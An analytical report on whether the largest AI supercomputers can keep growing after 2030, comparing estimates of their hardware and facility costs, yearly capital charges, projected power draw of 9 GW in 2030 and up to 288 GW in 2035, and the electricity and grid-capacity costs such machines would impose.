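# Compute growth after 2030: what ever-larger AI supercomputers would cost in money and power, and whether they would pay

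## AI supercomputers, their costs and the question to be forecast

An AI supercomputer is a large set of specialized chips, at one site or at closely linked sites, that can work together to train a single AI model. Companies such as Google, OpenAI and Anthropic develop their models on these machines and use the same kind of equipment to run the finished models for customers. The largest machines cost tens of billions of dollars and need as much power as a mid-sized city. Each year from 2019 to 2025, the power draw of the leading machine doubled and its hardware cost almost doubled. Whether this growth can continue after 2030, and whether it would pay, depends on several quantities that are easy to confuse.

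### Training, serving and the unit of computation

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders et al., 2025) defines an AI supercomputer as a system that stands on one contiguous campus, contains chips suited to AI training, and had at least 1% of the performance of the world's leading system when it started up. The threshold is relative because hardware improves so quickly that almost every system would soon exceed a fixed one. The definition above is looser because it also includes closely linked sites. It suits a forecast better, since a company that cannot get enough power in one place may spread a training run over several, as Pilz and colleagues expect.

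Engineers count a chip's work in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP per second (FLOP/s) measures a machine's speed, and training compute is the total FLOP used to train one model. Colossus, in Memphis, was the world's leading AI supercomputer in March 2025, with a rated speed of 2 × 10^20 FLOP/s. At full rated speed, it could do about 1.7 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days (8.64 million seconds). Real training runs reach only part of the rated speed, so this figure is an upper limit.

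During training, the chips repeatedly pass text, code or images through the model, measure its errors and slightly adjust its internal numbers, called parameters. The chips have to share their adjustments as they go, so they need very fast links, and one big machine is more useful for training than many scattered small ones. Serving users, which the industry calls inference, does not change the parameters. Each request occupies a few chips briefly and is independent of the others, so a company can serve its customers from many sites.

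Training and deploying models involve much the same arithmetic, and one building can do both. Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI hardware through satellite images and permits, defines an AI data center as a site whose chips may be used to experiment on, train and deploy models. Experiments take a large share of the computing. Epoch AI estimates that final training runs made up less than a quarter of research and development spending on compute at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A machine that has finished a training run can then serve paying users, so its owner need not recover the whole price from one model.

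### What a gigawatt refers to

A gigawatt (GW) is a billion watts of power, the rate at which energy is used. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy, and a site that draws 1 GW for all 8,760 hours of a year uses 8.76 TWh. A 1 GW site draws enough electricity for around a million American homes, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025).

Much confusion comes from not saying what a gigawatt figure covers. A chip rated at 1 kilowatt needs about 1.74 kilowatts of IT power once the rest of its server, the network switches and other computing equipment are included, using a ratio that Epoch AI's *Methodology* derives from a current Nvidia server. Cooling and electrical losses add to this. The ratio of total facility power to IT power is called power usage effectiveness (PUE), and Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for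 other operators. At a peak PUE of 1.4, the 1-kilowatt chip needs 2.4 kilowatts of facility power. A "1 GW" site could therefore hold a million such chips if the gigawatt refers to the chips alone, 575,000 if it refers to all IT equipment, or 410,000 if it refers to the whole facility.

Epoch AI puts average power consumption at 60 to 80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance, so a 1 GW site uses 5.3 to 7 TWh a year.

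### The price of a 1 GW site

A company's capital expenditure, or capex, is the money it spends in a year on long-lived assets such as chips and buildings. The newest detailed estimate for AI data centers is again from Epoch AI, which puts capex at $38 billion per GW of IT power. Servers and networking cost $26 billion of that, and the facility, land and grid connection cost the other $12 billion. The total is typically $30 billion per GW of facility power.

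In November 2025 Epoch AI had given a higher figure of $44 billion per GW, split into $30 billion and $14 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from the unit rather than a fall in price. The older figure was per GW of *server* power, which leaves out the switches and management computers counted in IT power. By Epoch's own ratio, IT power is 1.14 times server power, so $44 billion per GW of server power is equivalent to $38.6 billion per GW of IT power.

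Other estimates from late 2025 put the total cost at about $50 billion per gigawatt, including $34 billion for computing equipment. CRA's *EFLOPS MWs The economics behind data center growth* (2025), a consultancy's paper, puts the capital cost of a large data center at about $12 million per megawatt, which matches Epoch's $12 billion per gigawatt for construction. So the estimates differ mostly on the price of the computers. The newest chips may justify the higher figure. Digital Citizen's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Data Centers Could Cost $47 Billion Per Gigawatt* reports about 3,557 racks of Nvidia's Vera Rubin generation at $9.1 million each, or $32 billion before networking. But it is a weak secondary source, and Epoch finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over the years.

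Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* lists the Amazon site at New Carlisle, Indiana, where Anthropic runs its models, as having 1,037 megawatts (MW) of IT power and costing $39.3 billion. That cost comes from applying the $38 billion model to the site's power, so it is not independent evidence for the model. For machines of 2026, $38 billion is the better documented figure and $50 billion is a cautious one, and neither includes a private power plant.

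Hardware cost, which covers chips, servers and networking, is also distinct from all-in cost, which adds the building, cooling and power equipment. Comparing one company's hardware cost with another's all-in cost will by itself make a forecast wrong by about half.

### From a price to a yearly cost

To compare a price of $38 billion or $50 billion with a year's revenue, we need to convert it to a yearly cost, using the asset's useful life and the required return. The useful life is the number of years an asset earns money before its owner replaces it, which is a few years for AI chips and decades for a building. The required return is the yearly rate that investors demand for tying up their money, given what they could earn elsewhere at similar risk.

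The capital charge is the level yearly payment that repays the price over the useful life and gives investors their return on whatever is still outstanding. For a price P, a required return r and a life of n years:

capital charge = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

With r at 10%, P is multiplied by 0.264 for a five-year life and by 0.117 for a twenty-year life. For the $50 billion site, the $34 billion of computing equipment therefore costs $9.0 billion a year over five years, and the other $16 billion costs $1.9 billion a year over twenty. The total is about $11 billion a year, excluding electricity and staff. As with a mortgage, the annual payment stays the same while the share that repays the original sum grows. In the first year, $3.4 billion of the equipment payment is return to investors and $5.6 billion is repayment. By the fifth year, the return is $0.8 billion and the repayment is $8.2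 billion.

Computing equipment makes up 68% of the price here but 83% of the yearly charge, because it has to be replaced much sooner than the rest. Rasgon, an investment analyst whose estimates appear in *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*, also concludes that the true cost lies mainly in computing equipment.

A common shortcut is to divide each asset's price by its lifetime, as accountants do for depreciation. For the same site, this gives $7.6 billion a year, which is $3.2 billion too low because it leaves out any return to investors.

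The table gives the yearly charge in billions of dollars for both site prices, with a twenty-year life for the building throughout.

| Useful life of the computing equipment | $38 billion site, 10% return | $38 billion site, 15% return | $50 billion site, 10% return | $50 billion site, 15% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 11.9 | 13.3 | 15.6 | 17.4 |
| 5 years | 8.3 | 9.7 | 10.8 | 12.7 |
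| 7 years | 6.8 | 8.2 | 8.9 | 10.7 |

The annual cost depends more on how long the chips last than on the return. If chips last three years instead of five, the $50 billion site costs almost $5 billion more a year, whereas raising the return from 10% to 15% adds less than $2 billion. Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site, which includes electricity, maintenance, taxes and other running costs, is also sensitive to equipment life. The site costs $8.5 billion a year in the base case, about $13 billion if the equipment lasts three years and $7 billion if it lasts seven.

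A required return of 10% is modest. CRA puts the return on equity of an ordinary electric utility at around 10% and describes that as a fraction of what the big cloud companies earn on their spending. A company's past returns are not the same as the return its investors require of the next project, but a data center full of chips that may be obsolete in five years is surely a riskier asset than a power line.

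### The largest machine in late 2026

The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, which belongs to SpaceXAI (formerly xAI). Epoch AI estimates its IT power at 1,246 MW, which implies a cost of about $47 billion at $38 billion per GW. It is as fast as about 1.5 million H100s, the Nvidia chip usually used as the yardstick for computing speed. New Carlisle is second by power, at 1,037 MW, but the OpenAI site at Abilene, Texas, is faster and draws only 824 MW because its chips are more efficient.

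These numbers are rough and change quickly. On November 6, 2026, Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) still listed Colossus 2 second, at about 946 MW. Epoch says its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. For Colossus 2, that range is 890 to 1,740 MW, so New Carlisle could be larger. A forecaster can safely start from "a little over 1 GW".

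Colossus 2 may not be a single machine of that size. Epoch AI counts nearby buildings, usually within 10 km of each other, as one data center, even if no network connects them. SpaceXAI also shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, a maker of coding software, according to Epoch's site-by-site figures of June 2026. A site's power is therefore an upper limit on what a single training run there could use.

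### One machine, one company, one industry

Forecasts of AI spending often mix up the largest single machine, one company's whole stock and the industry total. The first two differ widely at Google. In Epoch AI's June 2026 figures, which include openings then expected by October, Google's 15 operating sites have the equivalent of about 2.2 million H100s in total, about 50% more than Colossus 2. Its largest site, at Pryor, Oklahoma, has only 310,000. Google would therefore appear to lag in a ranking of single sites despite its large total, which is a poor guide to the largest model it could train at one place.

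Two companies' totals can also include the same hardware, as at New Carlisle, where Amazon owns the chips and Anthropic uses them.

Epoch AI estimates that all the AI chips sold by the major manufacturers as of 2025 would need about 30 GW of power, including cooling and other overheads. McKinsey's *The cost of compute* projects that AI data center capacity worldwide will reach 156 GW by 2030, and that the 125 GW added from 2025 on will cost $5.2 trillion. That is about $42 billion per GW, including some power generation and transmission.

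If past trends continue, the largest AI supercomputer of 2035 will have a hardware cost of about $5 trillion. McKinsey's estimate for the entire world's AI build-out over the five years to 2030 is almost the same, but it covers thousands of buildings and their contents. Even if the world can find $5 trillion for AI by 2030, it does not follow that one company could put that much into one machine.

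### The question and the order of work

Pilz and colleagues project that if the trends of 2019 to 2025 hold, the leading AI supercomputer of June 2030 will use 2 million chips and draw 9 GW, and its hardware will cost $200 billion. At the same growth rates, the leading machine of June 2035 would draw about 290 GW, and its hardware would cost the $5 trillion just mentioned. The question to be forecast is whether companies will keep building machines that follow these trends, and if they stop, whether the cause will be power, money or falling returns.

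The analysis starts with the size of the machine, which determines the electricity bill and how many power plants, grid connections and chip factories someone would have to build in time. After establishing what is physically possible, the next step is to add the capital charge and the power bill to get the revenue that the machine must earn. Whether customers would pay that much depends on what they get from ten times more compute, and this in turn limits how much training spending could be profitable. The question of who could raise the money comes after that, because investors lend against expected profit. The last step is to work out how fast AI would improve if spending leveled off.

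"The AI boom ends" can describe very different events. If companies stopped buying chips, most of the existing stock would be gone within about five years, assuming a five-year useful life. A slowdown in the *growth* of spending would be much milder. Even if a company's budget stops growing, at $100 billion one year and $100 billion the next, it still buys another $100 billion of computers in the second year. Those computers are also faster, since the computing speed that a dollar buys has improved about 1.4 times a year. At that rate, a constant annual budget would buy 5.4 times as much speed after five years. Progress in AI would slow but need not stop, as researchers also keep finding ways to train better models with the same compute. Progress could also stall while spending still climbed, if each tenfold increase in compute brought little that users would pay for.

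## Projecting the largest machine from 2030 to 2035

The projection for 2030 is based on a dataset of just over 500 AI supercomputers from 2019 to early 2025, which Pilz and colleagues compiled from news results, company announcements and existing lists of supercomputers. They estimate that it covers only 10 to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer capacity. But it includes about half of the systems that matter most here, those used for the 25 largest training runs.

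The growth rates come from the 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest when they started up, with a separate trend fitted to each quantity. Speed grew by a factor of 2.5 a year, about equally from more chips and from faster chips. Power grew by a factor of 2.0 a year, and the cost of hardware by a factor of 1.9. Power grew more slowly than speed because speed per watt improved by a factor of 1.34 a year, almost entirely through better chips.

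They then extended the trends from Colossus in March 2025 to June 2030. The last column of the table continues the same rates to June 2035.

| | Growth per year (90% interval) | Colossus, March 2025 | June 2030 | Five-year multiple | June 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed, FLOP/s | 2.5 (2.4–2.7) | 2 × 10^20 | 2 × 10^22 | 98 | 2 × 10^24 |
| Chips | 1.6 (1.5–1.8) | 200,000 | 2 million | 10.5 | 21 million |
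| Hardware cost | 1.9 (1.8–2.1) | $7 billion | $200 billion | 24.8 | $5 trillion |
| Power | 2.0 (1.6–2.2) | 300 MW | 9 GW | 32 | 288 GW |

If the largest machine's power demand doubles every year from 2030 to 2035, while its hardware cost grows 1.9 times a year and its speed 2.5 times, power will rise from 9 GW to 288 GW and hardware cost from $200 billion to about $4.95 trillion. The machine will be about 100 times faster.

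Power equals speed divided by speed per watt, so it should have grown 2.5 / 1.34 = 1.87 times a year. Pilz and colleagues also describe power as doubling every 13 months, which is 1.9 times a year and fits their 9 GW. Growth of exactly 2.0 times a year from 300 MW would give 11 GW by June 2030. These differences are within the margin of error and hardly matter over one year, but they add up over the five years after 2030. Starting from 9 GW, a rate of 1.87 gives 205 GW, 1.9 gives 223 GW and 2.0 gives 288 GW.

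Projected hardware cost grows a little more slowly than power, so the cost per gigawatt would fall from $22 billion in 2030 to $17 billion in 2035. Epoch AI's finding that chip cost per watt has barely changed gives little reason to expect this decline. At a constant $22 billion per GW, the hardware of the 2035 machine would cost $6.4 trillion.

Neither figure includes the facility, for which Pilz and colleagues add about $10 billion per GW. This brings the cost of the 2030 machine to $290 billion and, on the original trend, that of the 2035 machine to $7.8 trillion.

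### The 2035 machine beside the American economy

The United States uses a little over 4,000 TWh of electricity a year, an average load of about 470 GW. A live tracker, *Power & grid demand*, showed a similar 427 GW at one moment across seven regional grid operators. The 2035 machine's peak demand of 288 GW is about 60% of the national average load. Data centers use only 60 to 80% of their capacity on average, so the machine would use 1,500 to 2,000 TWh a year, between a third and a half of what the whole country uses now.

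The 2035 machine's hardware would cost about a sixth of US gross domestic product (GDP), which is roughly $30 trillion a year. The yearly burden depends on how long construction takes. Spread over two years, the purchase would absorb about 8% of today's GDP each year. Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft together spent $413 billion on capital expenditures in 2025, according to Quartz (2026). The 2030 machine's hardware would cost about half that amount, and the 2035 machine's would cost as much as twelve years of spending at that rate.

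### Building the estimate up from training compute

Another way to project power starts from the training run instead of the machine. EPRI's *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper that the US electricity industry's research institute wrote with Epoch AI, uses this method to forecast power demand to 2030. The total computation in a run depends on how much power the chips draw, how much they compute per unit of energy, and how long they run. It follows that:

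power growth = training compute growth / (run length growth × efficiency growth)

If each year training compute quadruples, runs become 26% longer and chips become 40% more efficient, then power grows by a factor of 4 / (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27 a year. This is close to the growth that EPRI measures directly.

Splitting the trend lets a forecaster consider how each part will change. EPRI assumes training compute will keep growing by a factor of 4.2 a year, its rate since 2018. For efficiency, its low case is growth of 33% a year, the average of the rates for a broad set of chips (26%) and for the most widely used ones (40%). Its high case of 52% assumes that developers also switch to 8-bit numbers over five years. Shorter numbers let a chip do more operations with the same energy, in theory twice as many.

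Of its inputs, EPRI expects the growth in run length to change most. Runs have been getting 25 to 50% longer each year, but many now last more than 100 days, and the field moves too fast for developers to want to wait much longer for a model. EPRI therefore assumes growth of only 10 to 20% a year. Longer runs spread the same work over more time, so when run length grows more slowly, the machine has to grow faster. With these inputs, power grows by a factor of 2.3 to 2.9 a year. Epoch AI combines this with the historical factor of 2.2 and concludes that the largest training runs of 2030 will draw 4 to 16 GW.

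The 9 GW machine falls inside that range, but this is only weak confirmation because both projections draw on Epoch AI's data and its collection of chip specifications. EPRI also forecasts the power used by one training run, while Pilz and colleagues project the power of the whole machine, which may do several jobs at once. Between 2019 and 2025, the largest company-owned machines had about ten times the speed that the largest training runs needed. If developers put a larger share of each machine into a single run, training power could grow faster than machine power for some years.

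The length of training runs is the other reason projections differ. Pilz and colleagues find that the speed of company-owned machines, measured in the fastest number format each chip supports, grew 3.0 times a year. Run length grew 1.4 times a year, and 3.0 × 1.4 gives the observed 4.2 for training compute. If runs stop getting longer, machine speed would have to grow 4.2 times a year to keep training compute on trend. With chips becoming 40% more efficient each year, power would then have to grow 3.0 times a year instead of 2.1.

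Extending the machine trend ignores this problem. Pilz and colleagues calculate that if run length keeps growing at its past rate, the largest training run of 2030 may last 16 months. Developers would probably not accept that, so either machines will grow faster than they have so far or training compute will grow more slowly. EPRI leaves both possibilities open. It warns that the parts of its formula are not independent, because a company that reaches the limit on run length may train with less compute than the trend implies, and a company with more efficient chips may use them to train a larger model rather than to save power.

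EPRI ends its forecast in 2030 and expects growth in training compute to slow "almost certainly by the 2030s". Extending its range to 2035 shows why. The low end, 4 GW in 2030 multiplied by 2.2 each year, reaches about 200 GW. The high end, 16 GW multiplied by 2.9 each year, reaches about 3,300 GW, which is close to the world's average electricity load today. Over ten years, the more detailed method gives a wider range than the simple one.

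### Why another series reaches $770 billion in 2030

Cost estimates differ even more than power estimates. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* (2025), an essay on how long AI companies can keep raising their training compute, puts the cost of the 2030 training system at $770 billion, almost four times the $200 billion above.

Nesov extrapolates from the all-in costs of two generations of machines. A system with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips cost $4 to 5 billion in 2024. OpenAI's Abilene site was to have 400,000 to 500,000 chips of the next generation, Blackwell, in 2026. At an all-in price of about $4 million per rack of 72, those chips would cost $22 to 28 billion. Costs therefore grow 2.35 times a year, and at that pace a machine would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030.

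Three differences account for the gap, and their effects multiply:

| Source of the gap | Trend of Pilz and colleagues | Nesov | Effect on the 2030 cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the cost covers | $200 billion for hardware; $290 billion all-in | all-in | × 1.45 |
| All-in cost in 2026 | $20 billion | $25 billion | × 1.25 |
| Growth per year, 2026–2030 | 1.95 | 2.35 | × 2.1 |

Together they make a factor of 3.8. Mixing up cost definitions is probably the most common error in comparing such projections, but it explains less than half of the disagreement. Most of the rest comes from the growth rate.

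Both starting points are reasonable. Epoch AI's cost model gives about $31 billion for the 824 MW now running at Abilene, slightly more than Nesov expected. The growth rate has much weaker support, because it comes from only two systems, each with a range of possible prices. An increase from $5 billion to $22 billion means growth of 2.1 times a year, and an increase from $4 billion to $28 billion means 2.65 times. Continuing at these rates gives a cost anywhere from $430 billion to $1.4 trillion in 2030.

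Nesov calls a $140 billion machine "borderline plausible" and argues that the next step, to $770 billion, probably cannot happen unless AI has become far more capable by then. Otherwise, growth in compute would fall back towards the rate at which chips become cheaper.

Part of the cost is also profit for the chip maker. A reply below the essay estimates that avoidable profit margins make up at most about 60% of the all-in cost of a training system. If competition or in-house chips eliminated those margins, the $770 billion machine would cost about $310 billion with the same number of chips and the same power draw. A buyer planning to spend trillions would have a strong incentive to seek these savings, so the cost projections are less certain than the power projections, even where the growth rates look equally steady.

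### What the machines of 2026 add

Pilz and colleagues published their projection in April 2025, so there is now some evidence to test it. Colossus needed 300 MW in March 2025, and Epoch AI estimated that the largest site of September 2026, Colossus 2, needed about 946 MW. The largest site's power demand therefore grew roughly 2.2 times a year, slightly faster than the trend.

The 300 MW in this comparison is power for the whole facility, while the 946 MW is IT power alone. Converting the 946 MW to facility power with Epoch AI's usual factor of 1.4 raises the growth rate to 2.7 times a year. It is safer to take both figures from one source with one definition. Epoch AI puts the IT power of Colossus at 278 MW in February 2025, and growth from there to 946 MW is again 2.2 times a year. The original comparison gave the right rate only because the two estimates for Colossus happen to be close.

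Other reasonable ways of estimating the growth in power give similar results. Epoch AI finds that the record for IT power has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, which is growth of 2.3 times a year. Comparing just the first record, 237 MW at Google's site in Papillion, Nebraska, with the 946 MW reached two years later gives about 2.0 times a year. Ending instead with New Carlisle, which led Epoch AI's ranking in November 2026 at 1,037 MW, gives about 1.9. These rates are all close to the earlier trend, so there is no clear sign that growth in power has slowed.

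Speed appears to have grown faster than before. Epoch AI fitted a trend to ten successive records for computing capacity, set by a handful of sites since August 2024, and found growth of 3.3 times a year. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 2.5 because it is based on operations on 8-bit rather than 16-bit numbers. It is also very uncertain. When Epoch AI randomly varied the sizes and opening dates within their likely errors and refitted the trend 1,000 times, most results fell between 2.3 and 5.1. Over five years, the lower rate multiplies speed by 64 and the higher one by 3,450.

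Fitting a trend only to record-holders is risky because there are few of them, they arrive in jumps, and a site is more likely to enter the list if analysts have overestimated its size. The error can go in either direction. Power grew by a factor of 1.7 a year from Summit, the 13 MW record-holder of 2019, to Colossus in 2025, less than the factor of 2.0 that Pilz and colleagues found using the ten fastest machines at each time.

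The projection still starts from a single record-holder, and the result depends heavily on which one. The leading machine of June 2024 belonged to Meta, drew 40 MW and cost $900 million. Nine months later, Colossus drew 300 MW. The same growth rates applied to Meta's machine would have given 2.6 GW and $42 billion for June 2030, instead of 9 GW and $200 billion. That lower projection would have put the largest machine at about 190 MW in September 2026, and the sites of 2026 are large enough to show that Colossus was not an exception.

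Construction already under way gives some indication of growth over the next two years. In June 2026, Epoch AI expected no site to be much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, followed by a return to the trend around the end of that year. Growth measured in mid-2027 might therefore appear to have stopped. The largest planned site in Epoch AI's ranking is Microsoft's Fairwater in Wisconsin, with 2,263 MW of IT power in 2028, or about 2.7 GW for the whole facility. Pilz and colleagues project 2 GW for June 2028. Epoch AI includes only sites where construction has started, which in practice limits most of its coverage to the next two or three years, so the lack of a 9 GW site in the ranking is no evidence against one in 2030.

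### How much the growth rate matters

Pilz and colleagues extrapolate past trends without forecasting whether they will continue. Their 90% intervals cover only uncertainty about past growth rates, not the chance that companies run short of power, chips or money, or decide that a larger machine is not worth building. EPRI points out that doubling every year means growing a thousandfold every decade, which cannot continue for long.

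Every projection in the table starts from the 9 GW machine of June 2030, and only the growth rate after that date varies. The cost column uses a constant hardware price of $22 billion per GW.

| Growth in power per year | Five-year multiple | Power in June 2035 | Hardware cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 7.6 | 68 GW | $1.5 trillion |
| 1.6 | 10.5 | 94 GW | $2.1 trillion |
| 1.9 | 24.8 | 223 GW | $5.0 trillion |
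| 2.0 | 32 | 288 GW | $6.4 trillion |
| 2.2 | 51.5 | 464 GW | $10.3 trillion |

If the largest machine grows 1.5 times a year instead of 2.0, it will be less than a quarter as large in 2035. That would still be fast growth for heavy infrastructure, and few people would call it the end of a boom. The 90% interval for past growth runs from 1.6 to 2.2 times a year, so even a forecaster who is certain that the trend will continue should allow for a range of 94 to 464 GW in 2035.

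The projection also depends on when growth slows. The Amazon site at New Carlisle needs about 1.2 GW for the whole facility. If power demand grew from that level by a factor of 1.5 a year starting in late 2026, the largest machine would draw about 5 GW in June 2030 and 40 GW in June 2035. The 2035 figure is one-seventh of the trend projection, but still more than thirty times what New Carlisle needs.

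## Pricing the electricity

A machine's yearly electricity bill follows directly from its size:

bill = power in MW × 8,760 hours × average load × price per MWh

A machine's average load is the share of its maximum power that it draws over the year. At full load and $70 per megawatt-hour (MWh), 1 GW (1,000 MW) costs $0.61 billion a year. Electricity would therefore cost $5.5 billion a year for the 9 GW machine of 2030 and about $180 billion a year for the 288 GW machine of 2035.

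The simple estimate's assumption of full load is too high, since data centers average 60 to 80% of capacity, but its price of $70 per megawatt-hour is probably too low. Epoch AI's model of a 1 GW site uses a load of 71% and a price of $83.40, the 2024 industrial rate averaged over the states where companies are building data centers. It also adds 14% to the site's IT power for cooling and electrical losses, which the 9 GW and 288 GW figures already include. The electricity comes to $0.59 billion a year, almost the same as in the simple estimate.

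### Electricity beside the capital charge

The $50 billion site has a capital charge of about $11 billion a year per GW. Electricity makes up about 5% of the combined yearly cost of capital and electricity, so doubling the electricity price to $140 per MWh raises that cost by about 5%.

Electricity makes up a larger share of a machine's yearly cost when the machine is cheaper per GW. On the trend, the 2030 machine would cost $32 billion per GW with its facility, and electricity would be 8% of its yearly cost. The 2035 machine would cost $27 billion per GW, and the share would be nearly 10%. The share grows only if chips become cheaper faster than they become more energy-efficient.

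The highest price that a machine can afford depends on how much it earns:

break-even price = (yearly revenue − all yearly costs except electricity) / MWh used per year

If the $50 billion site runs at full load and its revenue exceeds its costs by 2% with power at $70 per megawatt-hour, it would break even at $96, ignoring staff and maintenance. With a 10% margin it would break even at about $200, and with 25% at about $400. Electricity would cost as much as the capital only at about $1,240. Nobody can forecast AI revenue to within 10%, so the price of power is unlikely to decide whether a machine pays unless the margin is already very thin.

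### What power costs now

Large electricity buyers often sign a power purchase agreement (PPA), a long-term contract to buy a plant's output at an agreed price. LevelTen Energy's *LevelTen North American PPA Price Index, Q2 2026* (2026) tracks the prices that wind and solar developers offer on the company's marketplace. The average solar offer fell 4.8% in the second quarter of 2026 to $61.40 per MWh, according to TaiyangNews' *Europe Solar PPA Prices Rise In Q2 2026 As US Market Softens*. PV Tech's *Solar PPA prices in Q1 2026 fall in Europe* reports that wind cost almost $15 per MWh more than solar in the first quarter.

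Prices differ more between regions than between quarters. At the end of 2025, a competitive solar offer was $49 per megawatt-hour in Texas, $81 in the mid-Atlantic region and $115 in New England, according to pv magazine. At these prices, electricity for a 1 GW machine at full load would cost $0.58 billion more a year in New England than in Texas, a difference of about 5% of the machine's total cost.

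These contracts supply power only when the sun shines or the wind blows, so a machine that runs day and night has to buy the rest elsewhere. The total cost of wholesale power, which also includes transmission and payments for reserve plants, is a better guide to the full price. In the mid-Atlantic region, it rose from $55.52 per MWh in 2024 to $82.67 in 2025, according to BriefGlance's *PJM Power Costs Soar as Watchdog Flags Market Failures, Data Center Strain*, a secondary summary of the official market report.

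### What new plants cost

A machine of several gigawatts needs new power plants, so the cost of building them matters more than existing electricity prices. Analysts compare plants by levelized cost, the constant price per MWh that would cover construction, fuel and upkeep over a plant's life and give investors their return. The table compares figures from *Levelized Cost of Energy+* (2026), a yearly survey by the investment bank Lazard, and *Levelized Costs of New Generation Resources in the Annual Energy Outlook 2026* (2026), by EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. Lazard's figures exclude subsidies, while EIA's include tax credits and are averages for plants that open in 2031.

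| New plant | Capital cost per kW | Lazard, per MWh | EIA, per MWh | Yearly bill for 1 GW at Lazard's range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gas, combined cycle | $2,400–2,600 | $51–129 | $55.51 or $77.46 | $0.4–1.1 billion |
| Nuclear | about $16,000 | $175–255 | $87.81 | $1.5–2.2 billion |
| Solar with batteries | about $1,900–3,200 | $61–156 | $94.20 | $0.5–1.4 billion |

The capital costs vary in reliability. The gas figure comes from recent quotes that Lazard collected for plants due after 2028. The nuclear figure is the approximate cost of Vogtle 3 and 4 in Georgia, the newest American reactors, at $35 billion for 2.2 GW. The solar figure is a rough inference from Lazard's cost per MWh. It assumes the panels average 20 to 30% of their maximum output over the year and the owner recovers the price over 30 years at Lazard's 7.7% cost of capital.

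Cost per kilowatt makes solar look cheaper than it is for this purpose. Supplying an average of 1 GW would take 3 to 5 GW of panels, which would cost $6 to 16 billion with batteries, and the batteries in EIA's example last only four hours. A gas plant that can run nearly all the time would need little more than 1 GW of capacity, which would cost about $2.8 billion. That would add less than 6% to the price of a $50 billion site. If the site's price includes the plant, the electricity bill should include only fuel and upkeep, because using the levelized cost would count construction twice.

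Electricity from new gas plants has become more expensive as demand has grown. Lazard's average cost for a new combined-cycle plant rose from $78 to $90 per MWh in one year (Gas Outlook, 2026), and at the latest quotes it would be $107. A 25% change in the gas price moves the cost by only about $7. EIA's estimate is $77.46 under a federal rule that limits new plants without carbon capture to 40% of full output over the year. If the rule is repealed, the estimate falls to $55.51, because the plant can spread its fixed costs over more hours.

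The two sources disagree most about nuclear power. Tax credits, which lower Lazard's lowest figure to $129 per MWh, explain part of the gap. But Lazard also relies on Vogtle's actual cost, whereas EIA models a future plant. Until someone builds a reactor for much less than Vogtle, Lazard's range is the safer assumption. The cost of nuclear power also depends heavily on the cost of capital. Lazard's average is $130 per MWh if capital costs 4.2% and $291 if it costs 10%, the return assumed here for the machine. Electricity from a restarted reactor costs only about $71 per MWh, but the United States has few closed reactors to restart.

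Even if electricity cost $255 per MWh, the top of Lazard's nuclear range, instead of $70, it would add only $1.6 billion a year to the cost of the $50 billion site. A machine that earns a 14% margin with electricity at $70 could absorb that increase.

### A buyer large enough to move the price

All these estimates assume that the buyer is too small to affect the price of electricity. This is a poor assumption for a 9 GW machine, and it cannot hold for a 288 GW machine.

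The clearest evidence comes from PJM Interconnection, which runs the grid for Washington, D.C., and 13 states from New Jersey to Illinois. Its customers pay for energy and also for capacity, which is a promise by power plants to be available in a given future year. PJM sets the capacity price by auction. The State of New Jersey's *An Investigation of PJM's Capacity Market* (2026) reports that this price rose from $28.92 per megawatt per day for 2024/25 to $269.92 the next year, and was $325.00 for 2028/29. The 2028/29 price was a cap agreed with state governors and the federal regulator. *Maryland Ratepayers Are Paying for Data Centers Built Elsewhere*, an opinion newsletter by Phillips, reports that the price without the cap would have been $554.72 in PJM's own simulation.

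The capped auction secured 138 GW, 6.8 GW less than PJM needs for reliable supply. The 2030 machine alone would need more than that shortfall, and the 2035 machine would need twice what PJM bought.

This price rise is minor for a machine's owner. At $325 per MW-day, capacity costs $119 million a year per GW, or $13.50 per MWh, which is about 1% of the yearly cost of the $50 billion site. Other customers could lose much more because together they buy far more power. Wholesale power in PJM cost $67 billion in 2025, according to Utility Dive, a trade publication. If a 9 GW machine raised that by 10%, other customers would pay about $6.7 billion more each year, which is more than the machine's entire power bill at $70 per MWh.

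New transmission lines add to the cost. *The Effects of Load Growth on Electricity Prices in the United States*, a literature review by Rivera Rivota, Weigelt and Simon Guevara (2026), cites an estimate that in 2024 customers in seven PJM states paid $4.3 billion for lines to connect data centers. It also reports wholesale prices up to 20% higher near data centers than in places more than 150 miles away.

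Backup supply would add to the cost. PJM plans a one-time purchase of new supply to fill its 6.8 GW gap, at an average of up to $555 per megawatt per day on contracts of up to 15 years. The Energy News Beat, in *Who Pays for the Data Center's Power Plant?*, estimates the maximum cost at $1.38 billion a year, before subtracting the plants' other income. Reserving 288 GW at the same price would cost $58 billion a year, a third of the cost of the 2035 machine's energy.

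A machine that can pause when the grid is short of power needs less backup. Ostrovsky (2026) writes in *What you need to know about AI energy use* that the grid could free 76 GW of capacity if data centers cut their yearly consumption by 0.25%, all of it at peak times. Leaving the $50 billion site idle for 0.25% of the year wastes about $29 million per GW, a quarter of the capacity charge. Pausing therefore looks cheaper than paying the charge, but Ostrovsky points out that data centers would already do this if it were easy, and training in particular needs steady power.

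### What households have paid

Data centers can lower other customers' bills as well as raise them. Much of a grid's cost is fixed, so a data center that uses spare capacity pays part of what other customers would have had to cover. One study reviewed by Rivera Rivota and colleagues estimates that each extra gigawatt of data centers could reduce household bills at PG&E, a California utility, by 1 to 2%. When the grid has no spare capacity and new plants cost more than old ones, each new customer raises the average cost.

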